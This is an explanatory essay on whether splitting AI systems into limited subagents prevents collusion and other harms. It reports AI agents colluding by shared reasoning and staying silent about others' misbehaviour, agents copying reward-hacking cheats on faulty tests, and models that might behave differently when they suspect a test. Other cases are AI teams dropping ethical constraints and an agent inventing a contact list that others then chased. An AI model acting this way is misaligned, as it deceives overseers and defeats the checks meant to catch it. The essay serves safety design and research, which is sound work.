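Adding more parts to a system makes collusion harder only if a single defector can expose it. One critic objected that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough support for a coup. A coup can succeed with only some of the circle behind it. A larger circle therefore helps the dictator when any member can expose the plot, but it may help the plotters when they need only a majority. A partitioned system should let any single part raise an alarm that reaches a person.

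Partition limits communication, repeated interaction and shared knowledge among subagents. It doesn't make them diverse, since commercial products usually run every subagent on the same model. Training specialists, as Drexler proposed in 2015, would help, but they would have to differ in how they make decisions as well as in what they know.

Drexler thinks developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals improve quality, independent critics catch errors, and a system with few connections is easier to maintain. For a large project, he would have several models propose plans, other models compete to find problems in them, and people use that advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents would carry out the steps, and separate systems would monitor the work and report to people.

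He is answering the view that capable systems will collude under every arrangement, so he needs to show only that some arrangements prevent it. Critics often miss how limited this claim is. To refute it, they would have to show that all, or at least nearly all, practical arrangements fail. Pointing out that two copies of one model might collude in a free conversation is not enough.

Drexler's logic is sound, but a developer needs to know which arrangements work and whether anyone will pay for them. A critic who accepted the logic made a similar complaint about copies of a system, saying that collusion between them seemed reasonably likely and nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that copies need care. He replied that designers should treat any number of copies as a single source of information and give opposed roles, such as proposer and critic, to different systems.

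David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two. He finds Drexler convincing that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this takes a large ensemble and a lot of careful design. He agrees with Yudkowsky about two systems in an unconstrained game, such as *debate*, a proposal in which two AIs argue before a judge. He expects the probability of collusion in such a game to approach 1 as the players become superintelligent.

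Dalrymple also favours methods in which collusion would achieve very little. For example, some algorithms search for the best solution to a problem and prove that nothing better exists. An AI can speed up the search by guessing where to look, and a bad guess can't make the answer wrong. The AI could waste time but has almost no other way to do harm. This works only for problems whose answers can be checked, such as scheduling deliveries.

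### What systems too weak to collude are good for

In an online exchange with Drexler in 2022, Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he questioned what use they would be. He argued that someone else would soon, perhaps within six months, build a stronger system that could destroy the world, so the weak systems would be useful only if they could prevent that.

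Drexler replied that systems can be bounded and still perform extremely well at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks on a country's defences. People could use them to find weaknesses and build physical defences before a hostile system exists, and could gather far more resources than a hostile system that appeared later. A stronger system could then still make plans, but would have few ways to carry them out.

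This answers Yudkowsky only if there is a period in which AI is good enough to design strong defences but not good enough to coordinate against its users, and if that period lasts long enough for people to build the defences. Neither participant offered evidence about how long it would last. Another participant doubted that careful developers could assemble such a system before less careful ones built an integrated agent, unless the careful ones had perhaps a hundred times the resources.

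Yudkowsky also objected that AIs that watch one another for deception have to think about AIs, other minds and deception. He guessed that it would be much safer, though still doomed to fail, to build one system that thinks only about a technical problem, and to stop the whole project if an alarm shows that it has started to reason about minds.

Supporters of partition want parts that know little, but they also want parts that can catch a clever deceiver, and these aims conflict. A designer can partly reconcile them by making most checks mechanical. A program that compares two numbers needs no knowledge of minds, and neither does a simulator that tests whether a bracket will break. But a reviewer looking for a deliberately hidden flaw probably needs to know how a deceptive programmer would hide one.

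### Twenty possible informers

A small calculation shows how much depends on diversity. Suppose a plot succeeds only if 20 parts all keep quiet, and each part independently reports it with probability 0.1. The chance that nobody reports it is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If 20 parts each have a 10% chance of informing, and they decide independently, they will stop the plot 88% of the time. If the parts are copies that all decide alike, they will stop it only 10% of the time, the same as a single copy would.

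| The 20 parts | Separate decisions | Chance that the plot survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated models | 20 | 12% |
| 5 models, 4 copies of each | 5 | 59% |
| 2 models, 10 copies of each | 2 | 81% |
| 20 copies of one model | 1 | 90% |

The 90% figure doesn't apply to every set of copies. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might report a plot in one run and ignore it in the next. If a model reports in a random tenth of its runs, 20 copies are as likely to produce a report as 20 unrelated models. But if the 0.1 describes uncertainty about the model itself, such as its developers' estimate of the chance that it is the kind that reports plots, the extra copies are nearly useless. Testers can tell these cases apart by giving the same model the same staged plot many times.

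The calculation also counts only parts that can recognise the plot, and in a strictly partitioned system most can't. If only three of the 20 see anything suspicious, the plot survives about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), even when the three decide independently. Limiting what parts know makes it harder for them to join a plot but also harder to notice one. A designer could give a few critics a wider view than the workers have, and no permissions except to send a report to a person.

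### How copies could agree without a message

Copies can also make the same choice deliberately. Suppose two copies of a model play the cookie game, and each knows that the other is a copy in the same position. Each can reason that the other will reach the same conclusion it does, so either they let each other steal and both gain a point, or they don't and both lose one. Each chooses to let the other steal, so they collude without communicating.

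*A Common-Sense Case* compares this to two criminals the police question separately. If they know each other well enough, each can guess which alibi the other will invent, and their stories match. A third man they hardly know tells a different story, so his looks like the lie. According to the essay, people would be in the third man's position, because they can't predict how superintelligences reason, and superintelligences can't predict people as precisely as they can predict each other.

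The copies learned the same way of reasoning in training, so they would reach the same conclusion even if they could not communicate at all. Restricting their channels therefore has no effect on this kind of agreement. Lampson's covert channels are a separate problem because they involve sending a message.

Copies can reach this kind of agreement on a general policy such as "never report another copy", which depends only on what they already share, but not on a fact that only one of them has learned. If the reader in the invoice system sees an attacker's bank account number, the payer can't work out the number by imagining what the reader would do. Drexler points out that limiting communication can prevent coordination that needs new shared knowledge, and that parts without a shared clock will struggle to act at the same moment.

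Staying silent about another part's misbehaviour is the easiest way for copies of a model to collude, because they don't need to share new information or coordinate their timing. Restricting communication therefore protects a system much better against a joint theft than against a reviewer that deliberately ignores misbehaviour. The remedy for the second problem is to use a different model, or a person, as the reviewer.

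*A Common-Sense Case* argues that superintelligent systems would come to think alike wherever they started, because there are many ways to reason badly but few ways to reason well. If so, the differences between models that Drexler counts on would fade as systems became more capable. The argument is purely theoretical, and two excellent reasoners with different information can still reach different conclusions. A part that doesn't know whether the others are similar to it also can't safely assume that they will make the same choice.

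Christiano suggested that developers could choose how their systems make decisions, and avoid methods in which a system treats another system's choice as following from its own. Drexler's critic would have welcomed this but knew of no way to do it. A language model's way of making decisions is whatever training produces, since developers don't write it as explicit code.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

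The best experimental evidence about groups of present-day agents concerns cheating rather than conspiracy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could fail the incorrect test, report it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

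Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Much of the effect came from the word "accepted". When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, since they could still read the rejected code and learn from it how to pass. Vaid suggests that future research test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

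This was imitation, and no agent proposed a plan, concealed an agreement or tried to weaken its overseers. A comment on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* defines collusion as a secret agreement, which usefully distinguishes it from cooperation. By that definition, agents that openly share code, even bad code, are cooperating, but they would be colluding if they agreed to hide it from the person who checks their work. Vaid's results are therefore weak evidence about whether superintelligent systems would make deals with one another.

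These results undermine the assumption that the parts decide independently. An agent's chance of cheating depended heavily on what it had seen another agent do, so 20 honest agents can't count as 20 independent safeguards once they read one another's work. A checker that sees how other checkers voted has the same weakness.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of just six neighbours, without any label, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with planted records, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead its neighbours to cheat too.

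Each agent in these networks had only six neighbours out of a possible 255, about 2% of the connections in an open network, and the cheating still spread. A designer who only removes connections should expect to slow the spread rather than stop it. But each remaining connection carried a complete program, and a form with a few numbers in it couldn't have shown an agent how to cheat. Such a form might still tempt agents to cheat, because seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%.

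Seeing a cheat accepted made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem, but little of this effect carried over to a fresh agent. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39% and 32% respectively. This is good evidence for ending runs early and handing over as little as possible.

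Honest agents could also help if they spoke up in time. When a cheat carried no label, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it. There is less sign of resistance outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents found a message board and picked up exploits there, with no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm.

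The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This fits Drexler's case for diversity, since a team with one such member would have had a reliable informer. But in another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a developer would have to test each combination of model and job.

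### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Diversity can also disappear while developers are building the parts. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on what was left. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than it had before the training.

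Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when they do, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as a condition for it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which they measure as

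$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

where $h$ is the model's internal activity on a prompt $x$. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal layout can imitate those numbers most easily by learning a similar shift, and the shift brings the love of cats with it. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. A different base model represents the same ideas in different directions, so the numbers don't push it towards cats.

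The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained models with LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. LoRA takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same introduction as in training, but in only 12.9% without the introduction. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in large OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the training method it offers to customers, so those models may have been trained with LoRA too.

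A trait can pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model that had been given a favourite animal scored each list, and training rewarded the student for high scores. The student saw nothing that the judge wrote, but its preference still moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small. A shift of the size Kim and Choi use as an illustration makes one animal's name about 7% more likely relative to another's. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

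Subliminal learning happens only during training. A subagent with frozen parameters doesn't acquire a preference for owls by reading another subagent's numbers, so a running system like the one in the invoice example isn't at risk from it. The risk arises when developers train the subagents. If they train ten specialists on material written by one general model, and all of them share its base, the specialists might inherit the same hidden leaning, and an auditor who read all the training material wouldn't find it. A reviewer trained on the scores of the model it will later review might inherit that model's leanings in the same way. Building the reviewer on another company's base model looks like a fairly reliable precaution, because researchers consistently find that the effect weakens or vanishes between unrelated models.

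Language models can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so a message that people can read may carry more than they notice.

### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Researchers could measure directly whether parts act as independent informers. They could first test each part alone to learn how often it reports a harmful plan, then give a 20-part system several hundred staged opportunities to let such a plan through. If each part reports 10% of the plans when alone, independent parts should leave about 12% unreported. If about 90% went unreported, that would mean the parts were deciding as one. Researchers should expect about 50% if the parts decided as one about half the time and independently the rest.

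Researchers could usefully compare teams that differ in one respect. They could build teams from copies of a single model, from models that share a base, and from models made by separate companies. Each team would run first with free text between the parts and then with no messages. If copies coordinated just as well without messages, they would be agreeing because they reason alike, and narrow channels would be the wrong defence. If coordination collapsed without messages, Drexler's conditions would look much stronger.

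A model that suspects a test might report every staged plot and stay silent about a real one. Drexler suggests restarting copies from the same saved state many times and varying the situation each time. The copies remember none of the earlier trials, so they can't learn what a test looks like by comparing them. They could still recognise an unrealistic test, so the staged plots would have to resemble real work closely. Researchers would also need to check whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

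Yudkowsky's claim concerns systems far more capable than today's models, so a good result with today's models wouldn't refute it. The trend across generations would be more informative. If the parts' decisions became more alike with each generation, even between models from different companies, that would support his claim. It would become harder to defend if members of diverse teams kept reporting one another as the models became much more capable, although their behavior could still change suddenly at some higher level of capability.

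Answering his question about weak systems requires a different measurement on the same models. For each generation, researchers could record how well diverse teams resist collusion and how much the same teams contribute to defensive work, such as finding and fixing security holes in power station and hospital software. Drexler's argument requires at least one generation that does well on both measures, early enough for people to use it.

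## Whether a whole made of limited parts stays limited

A partitioned system could do harm through the way its parts work together, even if every part were honest, ignorant and short-lived. Drexler acknowledged in 2015 that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, since people could combine specialists into a system with "emergent and effectively unconstrained" capabilities. His examples of useful combinations are also reasons for concern. A brain combines regions for sight, hearing and movement, an engineering team combines different trades, and a market combines millions of people who each know very little about the whole. Drexler thought that even a system that followed his engineering plan exactly might pose unacceptable risks.

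Collusion has nothing to do with this objection, which applies even if no part has a harmful aim.

### A loop that no part plans

Suppose a news website divides the choice of headlines among three parts:

1. The *writer* receives an article and a few successful old headlines, and proposes 20 new ones.
2. The *scorer* predicts how many readers will click on each.
3. The *publisher*, a short ordinary program, puts the best one on the site, counts the clicks and stores the result in a catalogue.

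In the first week, the winning headline for a story about buses is "New timetable starts Monday". The next week, "Bus changes could leave you stranded" gets more clicks, so it goes into the catalogue and the writer sees it as an example. After a few months, most of the site's headlines are alarming and some are barely true. No part planned this, remembered the previous week or was told to frighten readers.

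It happened because generation, evaluation and memory together amount to search. A search tries some options, keeps those that score well and starts the next attempt from them. Animal breeding works the same way, and it can change a species greatly without the animals planning anything.

A rough calculation shows how much the catalogue matters. Suppose the appeal of the writer's headlines follows a bell curve. The best of 20 will then be about 1.87 standard deviations above the writer's average. Without a catalogue, every week's winner beats the same average by about that much. With one, if the next proposals vary just as widely around the last winner, the gains add up:

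$$\text{gain after } t \text{ weeks} \approx 1.87\,t \text{ standard deviations}$$

The total gain after ten weeks is 18.7, whereas proposing all 200 headlines in one week would gain about 2.7. Real headlines would improve much less, since the writer copies imperfectly and eventually runs out of better ideas.

Limits on the individual parts do little to stop this. Checkpoint/restart resets the writer but not the catalogue. Even if myopic training rewards the writer only for today's headline, the catalogue will still carry the result into next week. A narrow channel doesn't help much either, because a headline is only a few words long.

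Drexler's engineering office has the same three ingredients: design generators, evaluators and a catalogue. It also has to search to find good brackets. But its evaluators score designs in a simulator for strength and mass, so the search mostly finds better brackets. The headline system's score comes from people's behaviour, so its search finds ways to influence them. What a loop's score measures therefore matters more than how capable its parts are.

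The website could stop using clicks as the score, have an editor approve each catalogue entry, or empty the catalogue every month. All three would probably reduce clicks, which are why the owners wanted the system.

### Whoever divides the work

An orchestrator must see the whole job to divide it, and if it also has broad permissions, the system again contains an unpartitioned agent. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Anti-patterns and Common Mistakes* calls this the "God Coordinator". Gooen proposes separating strategy, tactics and execution so that no component has the full context.

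In a delivery company, for example, the strategy part might see only summary figures and set a goal of halving late deliveries in the north. The tactics part would receive that goal and a list of permitted measures, and choose to move two vans. The execution part would change the rota without learning why. Gooen would have the parts exchange forms with task numbers, priorities and deadlines, because a request to "prioritize the important tasks" leaves too much open to interpretation.

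Hyland and colleagues propose the other three remedies in the table. Each one gives up something that a single, well-informed orchestrator would provide.

| Remedy | How it limits the orchestrator | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | It can only send tasks to listed parts under published rules | It can't make a new plan when the rules don't fit |
| Several orchestrators | Each checks the others' plans | More computation, and delays when they disagree |
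| Escalation to people | A person makes the decisions that affect safety | Waiting, and the time the person needs to understand the case |
| Strategy, tactics and execution | No layer has both the aim and the details | Information lost between layers, so a bad plan is harder to notice |

The second remedy may also protect less than it seems to. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second orchestrator could therefore easily approve the first one's mistake.

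Gooen's separation works only while the messages stay narrow. If the three layers can write freely to one another, they can reconstruct the information that was split among them. An orchestrator's limits can also loosen over time. Gooen describes a component that starts with permission to read files and over 12 weeks gains the ability to write files, use the network and run programs, while its owners still rely on the risk estimate from the first week.

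Gooen also tries to quantify the danger. In an example from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, a coordinator has an expected cost of $520. Of this, $404, or 78%, comes from *defection*, meaning that the component in effect pursues something other than its owner's interests, and the rest comes from accidents. Nobody measured these figures. Nearly all of the $404 comes from multiplying an assumed 0.4% chance that the coordinator deliberately grants excessive permissions by an assumed loss of $100,000. If the chance were 0.1%, defection would account for 47% of the expected cost. The example illustrates why a coordinator needs different safeguards from a summariser, but the percentage isn't evidence of the actual risk.

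### Parts that cannot see the purpose

A part without context can't judge what its work is for. Someone who wants an unpartitioned agent's help with a harmful project usually has to reveal a good deal about it, and the agent may refuse. In a partitioned system, each part may receive only a piece of the project that looks harmless. For example, a part asked to "write a polite reminder about an unpaid bill" can't tell whether the bill is real.

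Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but partitioning a system removes some of that protection. The problem also exists outside partitioned systems. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. Hyland and colleagues cite this work in listing ways distributed systems can fail.

A person or a separate model could review the original request and the full plan before any subagent receives its part, with power only to approve or refuse. Like the critics that watch for collusion, this reviewer would need to see more than the subagents do, and it could judge only what the request reveals. Hyland and colleagues list as an open problem how a system should check that it has divided a task safely.

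### Groups compared with single agents

The best evidence of what happens when nobody keeps track of the whole task comes from Anthropic. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that ran on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client, in a scenario based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

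The consultants had separate roles and exchanged emails. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them. Other models then scored each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the published principles behind Claude's training.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business value and much worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. They also refused more often, but still scored 2.27 points higher when refusals were left out. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who wrote them found the same pattern, with average scores of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

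The transcripts suggest why. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that made financial projections or searched the web mostly didn't consider them. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Constraints that the manager left out of a subtask tended to disappear.

The news task was similar to the headline loop. Each system had to maximise views by recommending 50 articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. Most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational words, while most teams used a language model alone. In one team, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without comment.

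A newer model closed most of the gap, but not on every task.

| Task | Single agents' lead in ethics with Opus 4.1 (scale of 0 to 1) | Lead with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the first two tasks, the teams' advantage in business value nearly vanished as well, which suggests that much of it had come from dropping constraints. On the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount. Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two GPT models did not show a consistent one. All these models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about present systems. Still, the result shows that a team of well-behaved agents cannot be assumed to behave well.

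Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in different layouts, and found that the layout made little difference. None of these teams was strictly partitioned, and stricter partitioning would give each agent an even narrower view of the task.

Discussion between agents can shift their judgement too. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each case for up to six rounds. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, the odds of a more accepting rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. All six models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harms, such as pulling a switch that kills someone, did not change significantly.

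Human groups shift the same way, apparently because they pay more attention to outcomes. The models instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. These are opinions about imaginary cases, so they are weaker evidence about conduct than the results of Shen and colleagues' tasks.

Agents' conduct can worsen even without a common goal. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents traded by email on behalf of separate owners, and 12.6% of their emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a similar reply by 1.65, and running low on stock multiplied them by 1.58. The study had no single agent for comparison, so these figures can't show that grouping caused the behaviour, but they suggest that it spreads from one trader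 to another.

These experiments suggest different remedies. Narrow channels should weaken the effects of discussion and bad example, but they could make the problem of dropped constraints worse. Designers can deal with that problem by writing the constraint into every task form or, better, by enforcing it on the final output with ordinary code. For example, a news recommender could reject any article that fact-checkers have marked as false, even if its subagents recommend it.

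### General intelligence from a network

A network might gain new abilities, as well as bad habits, from its members' interactions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that *artificial general intelligence*, an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. In their example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations and an orchestrator writes a report that none of them could produce alone.

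Leading models can now do each of these jobs, so the example is dated, but the economic argument holds up better. Many tasks don't justify the price of the strongest model, so companies will keep buying cheaper specialists and software that routes work between them. Shared communication standards make those specialists easier to connect. General ability could then build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It could also arise without an orchestrator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. A network that sets its own objectives might even include people it hires for physical jobs.

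If a patchwork of limited agents developed broad abilities, people might not notice. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. They also suggest mapping which agents communicate and looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

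They propose four layers of safeguards:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Closed trading environments with guarded exits; automatic halts; deposits that agents lose if they misbehave |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attack; a reliable way to stop it; its own sealed environment |
| Monitoring | Live measures of risk; trained human overseers; searches for clusters of growing ability |
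| Regulation | Legal liability; insurance; limits on concentrated computing power |

Some proposals would partition a whole economy of agents. A firewall might stop agents that run code from contacting agents that hold data, except through a slow, monitored gateway. If a group's test scores jumped or the group began creating new agents quickly, the system could isolate it and cut its computing resources.

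Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A market sealed off from the outside world is safest but nearly useless, because its value comes from affecting that world, and every connection to it is a possible leak. A capable network could send human checkers more requests than they can handle. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win customers from careful ones. They would offset this with safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

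The proposal assumes somebody can set the rules of the market. A company that runs its own partitioned system can do that, but agents on the open internet have no common owner. The company can also test its assembled system for dangerous abilities before using it, and should do so even if every part has passed such tests alone.

### When more parts mean more accidents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* helps in judging whether extra parts will make a system less reliable. Perrow distinguished *linear* systems, in which operators can see how each step affects the next, from *complex* ones, in which components affect one another by many routes and operators get only indirect or ambiguous information. Either kind can be tightly or loosely coupled, and loosely coupled systems tolerate delay.

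| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Invoices go through the pipeline and wait until evening for payment | The same pipeline pays each invoice at once |
| Complex | Research agents share notes, and a person reviews them before anyone acts | Agents share files and act on one another's changes immediately |

Perrow expected the worst accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants.

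Extra steps make even a linear system less reliable if nobody checks them. With 20 steps that each work 99% of the time, the chain works only 82% of the time. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors.

Missing information makes this worse. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure city or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the contractor is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure city would have made the booking agent ask.

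Agents in a complex system can also reinforce one another's errors. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

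No agent was trying to deceive the others, and using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake. The shared folder caused much of the damage because it let every agent pass information to every other without sending a message. Any folder that all agents can read and write has this effect, even in a system that routes messages through a central hub.

An extra part is therefore likely to reduce accidents if it checks one result against independent information and can stop the work, but likely to increase them if it gives the other parts something new to react to, especially when they react immediately. Waiting periods and approval steps loosen the coupling but slow the work. Designers can't use Perrow's theory to predict how many accidents to expect, and nobody seems to have compared accident rates for AI systems of the four kinds.

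### What can be proved about the whole

Ideally, engineers would prove each part safe and conclude that the system is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this doesn't work in general, because two agents that can't reach a forbidden ability separately may reach it together. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) gives a very short proof, which needs only one rule:

$$p_1 \wedge p_2 \Rightarrow q$$

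Let $p_1$ be knowing a password, $p_2$ be having access to the login page, and $q$ be logging in. An agent with only $p_1$ or only $p_2$ can't log in, but two agents that have one each can log in together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* correctly concludes that better design of the components can't repair this. But the theorem assumes that the agents pool what they have, and a channel that can't carry a password keeps them from doing so. If engineers know all the rules, they can also check the whole system directly. They list everything that any part has, add whatever the rules produce until nothing new appears, and see whether $q$ is on the list.

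Nobody has such a list for planning, persuasion or scientific skill. Hyland and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a chart on which a system is safe if no single ability exceeds a threshold. They concede that several modest abilities might together be enough to cause harm, in which case separate thresholds wouldn't protect anyone. They call for an "algebra of agent composition" that would predict how abilities combine, but so far this is only a research goal.

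Some guarantees about the parts also hold for the whole. *Global Types for Open Systems* (2018) proves that if two systems communicate safely and connect through compatible interfaces, the combined system communicates safely too. Communicating safely roughly means that no part waits forever for a message or receives one it can't handle. The proof doesn't cover whether the messages are true or what they are for.

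For the company that pays invoices, the difference looks like this:

| Property of the whole system | Do checks on the parts establish it? |
|---|---|
| The parts never get stuck waiting for one another | Yes, if their interfaces are compatible |
| No single payment exceeds $10,000 | Yes, if only the payer can reach the bank and ordinary code enforces the cap |
| No more than $50,000 leaves the account in a day | Only if something also adds up the payments across runs |
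| No text from an email reaches the payer | Yes for the designed channels, but not for covert ones |
| The parts can't reach a forbidden ability together | Only with a complete account of how their abilities combine |
| The payments serve the company's interests | No |

A guarantee about one part extends most easily to the whole system when every route to an action passes through one gate, because the gate works the same way whatever the other parts do. But a gate doesn't show whether many permitted actions together cause harm. To find that out, developers have to test the assembled system, and retest it whenever they add a tool or change the orchestrator. A test of the headline system would also have to cover many simulated weeks, because its first headlines would look ordinary.
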